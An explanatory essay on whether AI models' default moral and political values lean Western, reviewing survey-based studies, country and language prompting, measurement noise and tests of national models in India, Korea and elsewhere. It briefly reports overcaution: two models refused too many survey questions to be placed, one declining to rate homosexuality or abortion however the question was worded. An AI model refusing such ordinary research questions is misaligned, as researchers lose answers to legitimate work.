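# Western default values in AI and the case for cultural alignment

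## The complaint about Western defaults and two proposed remedies

The share of adults who say homosexuality is morally wrong is 5% in Germany and Sweden, 39% in the United States, 59% in India, 93% in Indonesia and 96% in Nigeria, according to Pew Research Center's *Americans especially likely to view fellow citizens as morally bad* (2026), which reports surveys of more than 30,000 people in 25 countries. Abortion, gambling and alcohol divide countries in a similar way, but some moral questions divide them much less. For example, at least half of adults in all 25 countries disapprove of extramarital affairs.

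People now put questions like this to AI models such as the one behind OpenAI's ChatGPT. A model's default values are the moral and political leanings it shows when nobody has told it whose views to reflect. Anyone who asks a question without such an instruction gets the defaults, and OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) puts the company's weekly users at 1.2 billion.

Critics complain that the defaults of the leading models match the views of people in rich Western countries and fit everyone else badly. Psychologists call the societies their field has studied most WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic. Atari, Xue and colleagues (2023) applied the label to AI in *Which Humans?* after finding that models' answers most resemble those of people from WEIRD societies. Anthropic's *Towards measuring the representation of subjective global opinions in language models*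 (2023) reported a similar result for one of the company's own models, though the populations that model matched best included some in South America.

Findings like these require a comparison with human answers, usually from the World Values Survey, a long-running project that asks people in many countries the same questions about values. Interviewers question nationally representative samples face to face, typically at least 1,200 people per country. In its 2017–2022 round, the project shared a core questionnaire with a European counterpart, and the combined data cover 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, *PLURAL*, 2026).

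### How default values arise

A model's default values come partly from its training text, partly from the people who rate its answers, and partly from principles its developer writes down.

In pretraining, developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of writing, much of it from the web, and the model learns to produce the continuations that writing makes likely. If most passages about marriage treat it as a choice between two individuals, and few treat it as an arrangement between families, the model is more likely to give individualist advice, even though no one decided that it should.

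Most of this writing is English. English accounts for 42.1% of the pages in Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers draw on, but only 18.5% of the world's speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Arabic accounts for 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers. Developers have then increased the English share further. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (Nayeem and Rafiei, 2026) puts it at about 93% for OpenAI's GPT-3, 90% for Meta's Llama 2 and nearly 90% for Anthropic's Claude 2.

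Those are old models, from 2020 and 2023, and developers rarely publish such figures now. In *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development*, Takase and Honda (2026) estimated the language mix of the training text for open-weight models, which anyone can download. They had each model generate 100,000 passages from an empty prompt and identified the language of each passage. For Llama 2, whose real mix is public, the estimated ranking of languages came close to the true one (rank correlations of 0.77 and 0.80 for two sizes of the model). By this estimate, the training text of every widely used open-weight model they examined had a far larger share of English than the web does. The method gives no figure for the closed models that most people use, so the size of their skew toward English can only be guessed.

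The English is also largely American. Nayeem and Rafiei searched six collections of pretraining text for 1,813 pairs of American and British forms, and found that American spellings made up between 73% and 87% of the occurrences of spelling variants. Spelling doesn't measure values, and it is only a rough sign of where text comes from, since an Indian newspaper can use American spelling. But the result fits with other evidence. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the English part of C4, a popular filtered collection of web pages, draws heavily on Wikipedia, patents and American news. Johnson (2026), in *Measuring the Machine*, writes of an "American accent" in early GPT-3, which sometimes altered or even inverted the values in texts from other languages.

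Pretraining produces a model that continues text, and developers use human ratings to help turn it into an assistant. Raters compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the developer then adjusts the model to make answers like the preferred ones more likely. Agarwal and colleagues write that these ratings have historically come disproportionately from Western, English-speaking people. Attempts to widen the pool have only partly succeeded. PRISM, a dataset of ratings from people in 75 countries, still drew more than 40% of its participants from the United States and Britain.

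It is hard to say how much a rater's values get into the model this way. A rater may prefer an answer because she agrees with it or because it is clearer and better organized, and we can't tell which from her rating. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* to argue against using ratings as evidence of anyone's values. The same ambiguity means that values can enter the model unnoticed. If the better-written answer happens to be more individualist, a rater who cares only about the writing still pushes the model toward individualism.

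Written principles are the only source of a model's values that a company controls word by word. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly sets out how the company's models should behave. When a user asks a moral question such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the model should lay out laws, social norms and different cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". When a user asks whether genocide is justified or slavery should be legal, it should say clearly that these are wrong. Someone had to decide to treat euthanasia and slavery differently. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee may propose changes, dozens have contributed text, and a group drawn from across the company approves the result, with some feedback from the public. OpenAI also concedes that its models don't yet fully follow the document. Where they don't, their answers still reflect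 the training text and human ratings.

### The one-ideology worry

Some critics mainly object that Western defaults lead AI to give bad advice to people from other cultures. Others have a larger fear, that AI used by most people will spread one set of moral and political views.

*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) states the complaint most clearly. It compared personal advice from Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 with World Values Survey answers from the user's country. All three models gave more individualist advice than local values would predict, and the paper warns of a "homogenization of values across frontier AI". If three rival companies' models lean the same way, a user who dislikes this can't avoid it by switching between them. Agarwal and colleagues think a model's help with everyday writing can end up "homogenizing values". Nayeem and Rafiei, writing about language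 more than morals, observe that once institutions rely on these models "their defaults can operate at global scale".

*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (2026), a study of AI models and the Igbo people of Nigeria, presents colonial schooling as the precedent for these models. Such schooling taught children to think in one language and live in another, and the paper calls AI models "a new frontier of this same alienation".

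The worry is justified only if models lean the same way and users' views move closer to those of the models. Comparing a model's answers with a survey can establish only the first condition. If users disregard what the model tells them, Western defaults are an annoyance and perhaps an insult, but they aren't spreading an ideology.

### Who should set the defaults

Yao and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft Research Asia and at universities in Asia, argue for cultural alignment, which they define as a model's ability to respond, across many culturally sensitive situations, in ways that match "the distribution of value-grounded judgments within a target cultural community". *'Too much alignment; not enough culture'* (2025) cites a looser definition, under which a model should mirror a group's "collective beliefs, values, and norms", as though its members all agreed. Under Yao and colleagues'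 stricter definition, a model for the United States should reflect the 39% who call homosexuality wrong as well as the majority who don't. A single verdict can't reflect both groups, so the model has to vary its verdicts across many conversations or describe the disagreement.

They choose the community mainly because many judgments depend on relationships and shared expectations, which one person's preferences can't settle. For example, what a daughter owes her parents depends partly on what people around her expect of daughters. The most direct way to act on this is a country default, a set of default values for everyone in a country or culture, whether chosen by a local developer, a government or a global company. Developers of sovereign AI, which is built or controlled within a country as a national alternative to foreign systems, often appeal to local values too.

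Individual customization lets users set the values that the model's answers reflect, or lets the model learn them from each user. OpenAI defends a version of this. Most of its principles are defaults that a user can override, including the one about not taking a stance, so someone who wants answers from a committed religious or political viewpoint can ask for them. The company's main reason is autonomy. It writes that if it trained models to obey only the instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A national setting might not satisfy people either, because Pew found moral disagreement within countries. In South Africa, 49% call homosexuality morally unacceptable, so either verdict would go against about half the country. In the United States, 59% of Protestants and 34% of Catholics call it wrong.

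Another option is to keep one default for the whole world but limit it to values most people can accept. This default could rest on human rights, on declining to take sides, or on both. The Model Spec is again the example, since it calls for neutrality on euthanasia but a firm stance against slavery. OpenAI's reason is that an assistant exists "to assist humanity, not to shape it".

OpenAI appears twice because customization doesn't remove the need for a default, since many people will never customize anything. The company proposes a shared neutral default that individuals can adjust. A default for each country that individuals can adjust is equally coherent. The disagreement is therefore about how the model should behave for users who have expressed no wishes, and how far those users may then change that behavior.

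### Language, knowledge and values

Researchers use the word "culture" for at least three different abilities, and a model can have one but lack another. It helps to distinguish them before asking whether any of these remedies works. In a test question from Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, who study Arabic models, a user took photos at a wedding and wants to know the best way to share them online. The model needs Arabic to reply and local knowledge to understand what guests in the region expect to happen to pictures of them. It also has to make a value judgment about how much that expectation should count against the user's wish to post.

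A model can work well in Japanese and still know relatively little about Japan. Takase and Honda compared Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a Chinese model, with Sarashina2.2-3B-Instruct, which is about a tenth of its size but was trained on a large amount of Japanese text. The larger model scored higher on math problems in Japanese, 76.0 to 60.4, but lower on a quiz about Japan, 49.9 to 68.2. Across the models they tested, knowledge of Japan rose with the amount of training on Japanese text, not with the total amount of training.

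Fluency in a language is also weak evidence of a model's values. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) calls fluency and cultural alignment "distinct capabilities". It cites a comparison with World Values Survey data in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese that found no consistent link between a model's multilingual skill and its cultural alignment. The Igbo study scores language quality and faithfulness to the culture separately.

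The gap between knowledge and values is the easiest to miss, and the best evidence on it comes from *Beyond Cultural Knowledge* (Altinisik, Mubarek and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 1,623 Arabic prompts to six models, and three native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for cultural appropriateness and explained each rating in writing. Google's Gemini 3.1 scored 3.84 and Fanar 2.0, an Arabic model from the researchers' own institute in Qatar, scored 3.83, but the raters gave nearly opposite reasons for the two models' low ratings.

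| Reason given for a low score | Gemini 3.1 | GPT-5 | Fanar 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular or Western framing | 28% | 33% | 6% |
| Excessive neutrality | 18% | 14% | 6% |
| Scriptural or factual error | 6% | 6% | 29% |

Gemini and GPT-5 mostly had their facts right but took a stance the raters disliked. Fanar took the expected stance but misquoted verses or invented sayings of the Prophet. The American models would have done better than Fanar on a test of facts alone and worse on a test of attitudes alone. The second row suggests that not taking sides won't please everybody, since these raters often regarded balance on a settled question as a Western position.

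One sentence instructing Gemini to answer from Arab cultural norms raised its score to 4.57, above every Arabic-specialized model. That score is an estimate from a program the researchers trained on the human ratings. The relevant knowledge was evidently already in the model, which needed only an instruction about which values to apply.

The researchers picked topics on which Arab and Western views clash sharply, so these prompts are not a fair sample of what Arabic speakers ask. Even on these topics, the raters, who came from Egypt, Sudan, Syria, Qatar and Algeria, did not always agree on what the Arab view was. On the most contested prompts, one rater would give an answer a 1 and another would give it a 5, each with a coherent reason.

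## What survey questions put to models show

Ratings by native speakers, like those of the Arabic answers, are slow to collect and cover one region at a time, so most researchers have used existing surveys. They ask a model a survey question, often many times, and compare the distribution of its answers with that of people's answers in each country.

In 2023, Atari and colleagues put World Values Survey questions to OpenAI's GPT and collected 1,000 answers to each. They compared GPT's answers on 262 variables with those of 94,278 people in 65 nations. GPT's answers were most similar to those from the United States and Uruguay, followed by a group that included Canada, Britain, Australia and Germany. They were least similar to those from Ethiopia, Pakistan and Kyrgyzstan.

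The researchers also found that GPT's answers tended to be further from the national averages in countries culturally more distant from the United States. Across the 49 nations with data on both measures, the correlation between similarity to GPT and an index of cultural distance was -.70, where -1 would mean a perfect straight-line decrease. Similarity to GPT also had a correlation of .85 with GDP per person, so it is hard to separate the effect of Western culture from that of wealth.

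GPT also completed two tasks from cultural psychology. In the first, it chose the two most closely related words from sets of three, such as "shampoo", "hair" and "beard". People in WEIRD societies more often pair hair with beard, because both belong to one category. People elsewhere more often pair hair with shampoo, because one is used on the other. GPT's pairings were closest to those of people in the Netherlands, Finland, Sweden and Ireland. The second task was to complete sentences beginning "I am". WEIRD people tend to name personal traits, while others more often name family ties and social roles. GPT mostly named traits, but the prompt asked how "an average person" might complete the sentences, so the result shows that GPT's description of people in general resembled how WEIRD people describe themselves.

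The correlation of -.70 shows that the match gets worse with distance from the United States. It doesn't show that the match with Americans is good, since some country has to come first even if none is close. When the researchers condensed the survey into a smaller number of underlying dimensions, GPT was near the WEIRD countries on the two that explained the most variation, but on the third and fourth it was an outlier from every human population. GPT therefore didn't closely resemble any population, though Americans were among the people it differed from least.

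### How Anthropic measured similarity

Anthropic assembled a larger set of 2,556 questions, GlobalOpinionQA, with 2,203 from Pew's global surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey. Its researchers put the questions to one of the company's models under three conditions. In the default condition, they asked each question as written. In the second, called country prompting, they asked the model to answer as someone from a named country would. In the third, they translated the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish.

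They recorded the probability that the model assigned to each answer option and compared it with the share of a country's respondents who chose that option. The similarity between model *m* and country *c* over *n* questions is

S(m, c) = (1/n) × Σ [1 − D(P, Q)]

where P is the model's distribution of answers to a question, Q is the country's, and D is the Jensen-Shannon distance between them. To calculate D, we first average P and Q to get a midpoint distribution M. We then measure how far each one diverges from M, average the two results and take the square root:

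D(P, Q) = √[½ Σ p log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q log₂(q/m)]

With base-2 logarithms, D runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans chose it. If we pool all the other answers, the midpoint between the model and the United States is 21.3% for the economy and 78.7% for everything else. The model diverges from that midpoint by 0.267 and the United States by 0.145. The average of these two divergences is 0.206, and its square root is 0.45. Subtracting that from 1 gives a similarity of 0.55. The other rows below use the same calculation.

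| | "A strong economy" | All other answers | Distance from model | Similarity to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 1.35% | 98.65% | – | – |
| United States | 41.2% | 58.8% | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Turkey | 48.67% | 51.33% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Russia | 83.08% | 16.92% | 0.78 | 0.22 |

Most Americans didn't choose the economy either, but the similarity is only 0.55 because the model put almost all its probability on one answer to a question that divides Americans. Under this measure, a model scores lower if its answers are less divided than a country's, even if it favors the same answer as that country's majority.

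Overall, the model's default answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries, even though the written principles used in its training encouraged it to consider perspectives from outside the United States.

### Default answers in newer models

Later tests found a similar lean in other models. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, compared eight models, including GPT-5, with survey answers from 66 countries and regions. They report country scores in most detail for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model. On a scale from 0 to 1, its alignment with respondents was 0.897 for the United States and 0.895 for Chile, but 0.788 for Myanmar and 0.786 for Egypt. China was among its six worst matches.

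Their paper also helps explain why South American countries keep appearing near the top. A country whose opinions are close to the world average will match almost any moderate respondent. Liu and colleagues therefore calculated how well the average of all countries' answers matched each country, and compared DeepSeek-R1 with that. The world average matched Chile even better than the model did, and matched the United States about as well. The model matched some other developed countries better than the average did, but it did worse for most countries, especially developing ones such as Egypt, Libya and Myanmar. This comparison is better evidence of a lean toward rich countries than a simple ranking, and the lean looks smaller by this measure.

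The lean also depends on the topic. Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026), in *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, asked GPT-4o-mini to rate how justifiable 13 acts are, from 1 for never to 10 for always. They asked in the languages of each country's own survey, without naming the country. The model's answers were closest to the public's for English-speaking and Western European countries. But it rated tax cheating, bribery and fare dodging as less justifiable than people did in most countries, including Western ones. It generally rated political violence as more justifiable than the public did, and its answers on this varied more from country to country than people's did.

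The Western pattern was clearest for homosexuality, abortion, divorce, euthanasia and casual sex, where the model's ratings stayed within the range typical of WEIRD countries whatever the language. The paper's results section describes the model as more restrictive than people outside the West, but its discussion implies that the model is more permissive.

GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but tests of models from 2026 gave similar results. Several use the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, which places countries on two axes calculated from ten survey questions. One axis runs from traditional to secular values, and the other from survival to self-expression values. Abels, Fernandez Domingos and colleagues tested models including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 and Qwen 3.5 in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026). They show the map for Google's Gemma 4, whose answers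 placed it among the Catholic countries of Europe when they asked it to answer as a typical human.

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, placed ten models on the map, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and four Chinese models. All ten fell in the self-expression half. Two other models refused too many questions to be placed. One of them, a small Llama model from Meta, declined to rate homosexuality or abortion however the researchers phrased the prompt, so it has no answers on two of the subjects that divide countries most.

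### Naming a country

When Anthropic's researchers asked the model to answer as someone from China or Russia would, its answers overall became most similar to those of people in that country, but individual answers could be badly wrong. About 31% of Russians, and about the same share of Americans, say that sex between unmarried adults is morally unacceptable. By default, the model answered "unacceptable" only 0.8% of the time and mostly chose "depends on the situation". When it answered as a Russian, it said "unacceptable" 73.9% of the time and "acceptable" 0.5% of the time, although 42.1% of Russians call it acceptable.

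Country prompting therefore turned an underestimate of about 30 percentage points into an overestimate of about 43. It also produced a difference between Russians and Americans that doesn't appear in the survey. Most people in Russia disagree with the model's conclusion, even though its explanation, which cited traditional Russian family values and Orthodox Christian morality, sounds plausible.

Later studies also find that country prompting helps on average but leaves much of the problem in place. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in an earlier test of five GPT models, country prompting improved the match for 71–81% of countries in the later versions. There was no improvement for the other 19–29%, and the Western lean didn't disappear.

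Abels and colleagues tested newer models on nine places at the edges of the cultural map, including Ghana, Jordan, Japan and Sweden, and added Britain for comparison. They found the same shortfall, in that country prompting moved the answers toward the target country but not all the way. Larger models were not clearly better at matching the target country.

The answers also varied far too little. A model that answers 2,000 times as a typical Jordanian produces something like one person's answers repeated 2,000 times. This fits the Russian example, where the model assigned a minority view to most of the population. Cultural alignment, as Yao and colleagues define it, requires matching the spread of judgments in a community, which is what country prompting does worst.

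Describing people's values worked better than naming their country. Abels and colleagues turned real survey respondents' answers to the map's questions into short descriptions of what each person values, then had the model answer other questions as each of those people. Averaging the results gave smaller errors for most combinations of model and country, with the largest gains for poorly represented countries such as Ghana. Adding nationality to the descriptions made only a modest difference. The method requires somebody to first find out what people in the country value. The model's answers also still varied too little, and the researchers needed a statistical correction to bring the spread close to that of human answers.

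### Changing the language

A user in Turkey is more likely to write in Turkish than to tell the model to answer as a Turk. Studies conflict on whether the language alone makes the model's answers reflect local values.

Anthropic found that even when questions were put in Russian, its model gave answers closer to American, Canadian and European opinion than to Russian opinion. One question was whether governments should be able to stop people from calling for violent protests. When asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model answered that governments should, which matched the 57% of Turks in the survey who favored letting the government intervene. When asked in Turkish, with no country named, its answer defended free speech.

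Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, got mixed results from six OpenAI and Google models. They asked each model to imagine surveying ten random people on a topic and write down the replies, without saying where the people lived. They checked whether the replies fitted American or local opinion better. American opinion was the better fit for five of the six models in Dutch, three in Danish and none in Portuguese. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, report that switching to the local language improved the match in over 82% of 240 cases.

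| | Languages | Form of the model's answer | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Russian, Chinese, Turkish | Probability of each option | Does the match with speakers' countries improve? | No |
| Rystrøm and colleagues | Danish, Dutch, Portuguese | Ten imagined replies | Is the match with the US better than with local opinion? | In 5, 3 and 0 of 6 models for Dutch, Danish and Portuguese |
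| Liu and colleagues | Eight, including Chinese, German and Vietnamese | Stated percentage for each option | Does the match with the country improve? | Yes, in over 82% of cases |

The findings conflict less than they seem to, because the tests differ. When a question is asked in Dutch, a model's answers can move toward Dutch opinion and still be closer to American opinion. Liu and colleagues would count that as an improvement, while Rystrøm and colleagues would count it as an American bias.

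But Anthropic and Liu and colleagues asked nearly the same question and got opposite answers. Liu and colleagues used newer models and the survey's official translations, while Anthropic had its model translate the questions and native speakers check them. Liu and colleagues also had models state a percentage for each option after seeing five examples of the format. That may encourage a model to estimate what people think, which would test its knowledge as much as its values. Since all of these changed together, we can't tell which made the difference.

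The improvements were also small. With no other instruction, asking in Chinese raised the average match with China from 0.812 to 0.837, and asking in German raised the match with Germany from 0.841 to 0.861. DeepSeek-R1's scores for the United States and Egypt differ by 0.11. The eight languages didn't include Arabic or Burmese, the languages of the two countries that DeepSeek-R1 matched worst. Vicario and colleagues did cover such languages, and found that the model's answers varied from language to language without reproducing the differences between the countries. Asking in a country's language seems to help somewhat in newer models, but it doesn't remove the lean.

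### Whether the answers measure values

All of this assumes that a model's answer to a survey question reflects something stable. A person who opposes abortion will say so whether the options run from "agree" to "disagree" or the reverse, but models answer much less consistently.

In *Polyglots or Multitudes?* (2026), Labat, Ollion and Yvon put questions from the European Values Study to over thirty open-weight models, asking each question in 5,760 versions. The versions varied in language, the order of the answers, whether letters or numbers labeled them, and whether the prompt ended with a space or a new line. Even the most consistent model, a large version of Llama, gave its most common answer in only 59% of versions on average, where random choice among five options would give 20%. Merging the options into agree, neutral and disagree raised the 59% to 77%.

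The average hides large differences in consistency between questions. The Llama model gave almost the same answer to every version of the questions about favoring men for jobs and about same-sex parents. Its answers were scattered almost evenly on whether work should come before leisure and whether people have a duty to have children. Some questions also drew consistently different answers in different languages. This suggests that models have something like firm positions on some moral questions but not on others.

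Results also depend on how a researcher collects the answers. In *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, Libovický (2026) let a small Mistral model explain its reasoning before answering. When he sampled its replies at random, as chatbots normally do, its average answers were about as far from Americans' as those of another Western country. When he instead took the most probable word at every step, the gap was more than eight times as large, and wider than the gap between Germany and Iran. The close match in averages was also partly misleading. People's opinions on different subjects are correlated, so someone's view of religion helps predict their view of working mothers. The correlations among the model's answers were unlike those in any of the countries he examined.

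Nguyen and Ahmad added up how much a model's answer to a question varied between repeated runs and between rewordings, and compared this noise with how much the models' average answers differed from each other. The noise was larger in 49 of 117 cases, or 42%. Changing the tone of the instructions from neutral to friendly or combative moved one model by 2.4 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

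These results should end the practice of labelling one model Finnish and another Uruguayan, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that models lean Western. Nguyen and Ahmad treat differences between models as the signal, so a real lean shared by every model would shrink the signal and make the noise seem overwhelming. Errors on single questions also partly cancel out over a long survey. When Liu and colleagues shuffled the answer options, each model's country scores barely changed, with correlations of at least 0.966 between the old and new scores.

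A harder problem is that people rarely give models bare survey questions; they ask for an essay, a post or advice. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose between pairs of countries on questions such as which has cooler people or is more democratic. They posed the questions either directly or within a request to write a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. In the model they used to compare these effects, changing the task significantly altered the choices in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for rewording and 5% for changing the randomness of the output.

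All five models favored the Global North more under the direct question than they did on average across the tasks. Audits that use only direct questions may therefore exaggerate this bias. Preferring a country is different from sharing its values, so the result doesn't transfer directly to the World Values Survey. The models also ranked 50 outcomes, from saving lives to receiving money. The overall order stayed almost the same between tasks, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the implied exchange rate between two outcomes typically changed by a factor of about 2.5.

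The best check on the survey results is how models answer without a list of options. The earlier studies of personal advice and of Arabic answers both examined free text, and both found a lean in the same direction as the surveys. However, the size of the lean and a model's exact place among the world's countries depend heavily on how the researcher asks the questions.

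## What tests of national and localized models show

A country that dislikes the defaults of American models can build its own model or ask a foreign company to adapt one. Governments are trying both, often citing local values. Researchers have started to test whether the resulting models reflect the values of the people they are meant for.

### Why countries want their own models

In *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign LLMs*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2025) found no agreed definition of "sovereign AI" and defined it by three features: domestic institutions develop the model, its training data is local, and its backers present it as a national alternative to the dominant English-centered models. India's BharatGen, for example, emphasizes training on Indian data to represent the country's many languages. The Korean companies Naver and LG train their models,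 HyperClovaX and Exaone, mainly on Korean text. The United Arab Emirates has spent years trying to develop models that are good at Arabic and reflect the country's culture and values, as Albergotti (2026) reports in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*.

Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, made the boldest version of the values argument when he told a government summit in 2024 that sovereign AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Nvidia sells the chips that such projects need. AI Singapore, which makes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asia, gives a more modest reason in its report *SEA-LION-v4.8* (2026). Languages with little training text get weaker linguistic and cultural support, and improvements in English don't reliably carry over to them. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring models' cultural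 leanings, reports that governments increasingly see a strategic risk in relying on models aligned with foreign norms for critical local decisions.

Other reasons have little to do with values. France's Mistral AI emphasizes European control of data and technology. The UAE wants an economy that can outlast oil, according to CSIS's *The United Arab Emirates' AI Ambitions*, and OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* cites innovation and economic growth as reasons for the company's partnership there. These reasons could be good even if every national model gave American answers about divorce. A foreign supplier can't withdraw a model that runs on domestic computers, whatever the model's values. The tests below bear only on the claim about values.

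Many of these models are also built on foreign ones. Versions of SEA-LION have used Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Alibaba's Qwen as starting points, and two other Southeast Asian families, Sailor and SeaLLM, use Qwen (*OpenSeal*, 2026). Their developers take an open-weight model and continue training it on regional text. This is far cheaper than training a model from scratch, but the new model starts with whatever defaults the original had.

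### Indian models and Indian opinion

The most thorough test of the values claim concerns India. *Fluent but Foreign* (Agarwal, Sitaram and colleagues, 2026) compared six Indic models, trained for Indian users, with six global ones, including GPT-4o. It first placed the models on the Inglehart-Welzel cultural map, using ten questions about values. When the prompt didn't mention a country, every Indic model landed farther from India than the United States does.

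Instructions helped only a little. Asking the models to answer as an average Indian moved the global models about 20% closer to India and the Indic models about 6% closer. Asking in Hindi moved the Indic models 18% closer to India, but also closer to the United States. Under some prompts, Sarvam-M, the best Indic model, was closer to India than the United States is, but Mistral 3.1, the French model it is built on, was closer still.

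Ten questions are not many, so the researchers also used 94 questions from GlobalOpinionQA on which Indians and Americans differ. They compared each model's answers with those of both publics, using Anthropic's similarity measure *S*, and divided the difference by the room for disagreement on that question:

lean = [S(model, India) − S(model, US)] / [1 − S(India, US)]

A lean of +1 is fully Indian and −1 is fully American. Sarvam-M's average similarity was 0.44 to Indians and 0.55 to Americans, while the two publics' similarity to each other was 0.48. These averages give a lean of (0.44 − 0.55) / (1 − 0.48), or about −0.21. Calculating the lean question by question gave nearly the same result, 22% toward the United States. Only two Indic models leaned significantly toward India, by 7% and 4%, and only when the questions were in Hindi.

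But the claim about the average American doesn't hold on these questions. Four of the six Indic models scored between 0.54 and 0.61 for similarity to Indian opinion, compared with 0.48 for Americans. For four of the six, the researchers also tested the original model, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of Indian training. In each cell, the first number is for the original model and the second for the Indic one.

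| Indic model | Built on | Similarity to Indian opinion | Similarity to American opinion | Score on a quiz about India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gajendra | Llama 2 | 0.47 → 0.61 | 0.51 → 0.61 | 57% → 45% |
| Airavata | Llama 2 | 0.47 → 0.58 | 0.51 → 0.59 | 57% → 52% |
| Aryabhatta | Gemma | 0.23 → 0.59 | 0.34 → 0.57 | 50% → 53% |
| Sarvam-M | Mistral 3.1 | 0.33 → 0.44 | 0.43 → 0.55 | 81% → 79% |

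All four models' answers became more similar to those of Indians, but also to those of Americans. We would expect this if training had mainly made the answers less extreme, since the measure penalizes one-sided answers. Gajendra and Airavata also did little better than chance on questions about etiquette, so their balanced answers may partly reflect confusion.

One of the 94 questions asks whether military rule would be a good way to govern the country. In India, 53% of people call it somewhat or very good, compared with 17% in the United States. Sarvam-M answered "very bad" 98% of the time. By the standard of cultural alignment, this is a failure. Correcting it would require the model to favor military rule in about half its answers, which many people who want Indian values in AI wouldn't want.

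The tests of customs are easier to interpret because they have right answers. Every model did better on the quiz about the United States than on the one about India. The American questions may have been easier, so it is more informative to compare each Indic model with its starting point. Only Aryabhatta improved on its starting point on the Indian questions, by about three points. On 29 scenarios about Indian etiquette, Sarvam-M got 35% right and Mistral 3.1 got 61% when told only that the scene was in India. Guessing would get 33%. In one scenario, a guest passes the salt with only her left hand, which many Indians consider disrespectful. Mistral 3.1 recognized the problem, but Sarvam-M didn't.

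Agarwal and colleagues suspect that the models have seen too little text by Indians, especially in pretraining. Several developers taught their models to follow instructions with English examples machine-translated into Hindi, which don't convey Indian culture. A small amount of such text can't offset pretraining data written mostly by Western internet users. The researchers didn't test this hypothesis by training a model on more Indian text. Krutrim-2, which an Indian company seems to have pretrained from scratch, also leaned American, so pretraining in India is evidently not enough by itself.

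### Writing with an Indian model

People more often let a model finish their sentences than ask it about military rule. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an earlier experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short pieces in English: one each on their favorite food, festival and public figure, and an email asking their boss for leave. Some saw suggestions from GPT-4o as they typed, and others wrote without them.

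The suggestions made the two groups' essays more alike. A simple program could tell Indian writers from American ones 90.6% of the time when they wrote alone and 83.5% of the time when they had help. For the email, which has no foods or festivals to identify the writer's culture, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%. Indians' assisted writing shifted toward Americans' unassisted writing more than Americans' assisted writing shifted toward Indians' unassisted writing. People who wrote alone about Diwali mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while one person who had help wrote of "family gatherings and joyous celebrations".

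This is some of the most direct evidence on whether users move toward the model, the second condition of the one-ideology worry. It concerns people's writing, though, rather than their beliefs. The researchers didn't check whether the participants wrote differently the next day.

*Fluent but Foreign* used the same tasks with 115 Indians. Some wrote alone, some had suggestions from GPT-4o, and some had suggestions from Sarvam-M, an Indian model, with or without an instruction that the user was Indian. The average similarity between the assisted essays and those that Indians wrote alone was 0.559 with GPT-4o, 0.575 with Sarvam-M, and 0.578 with Sarvam-M and the instruction. Sarvam-M therefore preserved Indian writing only slightly better. The groups without AI and with GPT-4o are the same size as the Indian groups in the earlier experiment, so they may be the same people. If they are, the assignment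 of participants to the two models was not fully random.

Sarvam-M's suggestions help explain the small difference. For foods and public figures, 92% of its first suggestions weren't Indian. It usually suggested Diwali as the festival, where GPT-4o suggested Christmas. But when one participant chose India's Independence Day, Sarvam-M suggested celebrating with a barbecue, as Americans do on theirs. When told that the user was Indian, it made only Indian first suggestions, but it still described food from an outsider's perspective, with phrases such as "spices that tell a story".

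### Models from other countries

India could be an unusual case. Chae and colleagues gave ten models multiple-choice questions in six languages, mostly from citizenship tests, school exams and civil service exams. One Korean question asks which of four festivals was not a major holiday of the Joseon dynasty. On the Korean questions, GPT-4o scored 87.6% and the Korean model HyperClovaX scored 71.7%. On the Chinese questions, the Chinese model Qwen2-72B came first with 85.3%, compared with 81.7% for GPT-4o. Typhoon, a Thai version of a small Llama model, scored 45.8% on the Thai questions, slightly below the original model's 47.1%.

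These tests measure knowledge, so a model can do well on them without sharing the values of a country's citizens. The models are also old, from about 2024. Still, local training seemed to help in Korea, where HyperClovaX scored more than 14 points higher than the large French and Chinese models and was behind only GPT-4o.

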